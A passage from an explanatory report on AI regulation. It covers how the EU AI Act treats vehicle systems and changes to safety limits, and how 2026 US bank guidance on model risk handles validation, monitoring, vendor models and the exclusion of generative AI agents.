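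The shop's discounts are unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act. Cars come under Section B of Annex I, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that only a few other articles apply to systems in that section. The duties for driving software therefore have to come from separate vehicle laws.

Loosening a safety limit could count as a "substantial modification" under the Act, which defines the term as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider might then need a new assessment. A provider that expects to adjust a limit should therefore specify the permitted range from the start.

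### US guidance for banks

US banks have guidance on models rather than binding rules. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced guidance from 2011. They now advise banks to validate a model before its first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor whether it still works as products, customers and markets change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the regulators suggest controls such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They recommend the same ongoing checks for models bought from suppliers, even when the supplier won't reveal the code or data.

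The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore covers a lender's default predictor but not a plain cap on the size of its loans. It probably also covers an adaptive conformal margin, because that is a statistical method. A bank that followed only this guidance could monitor its credit model closely and never test the guard that limits the model's decisions.

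The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, explains that they are new and changing quickly, and that the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them. Until specific guidance exists, each bank must choose its own controls for an agent that can move money.
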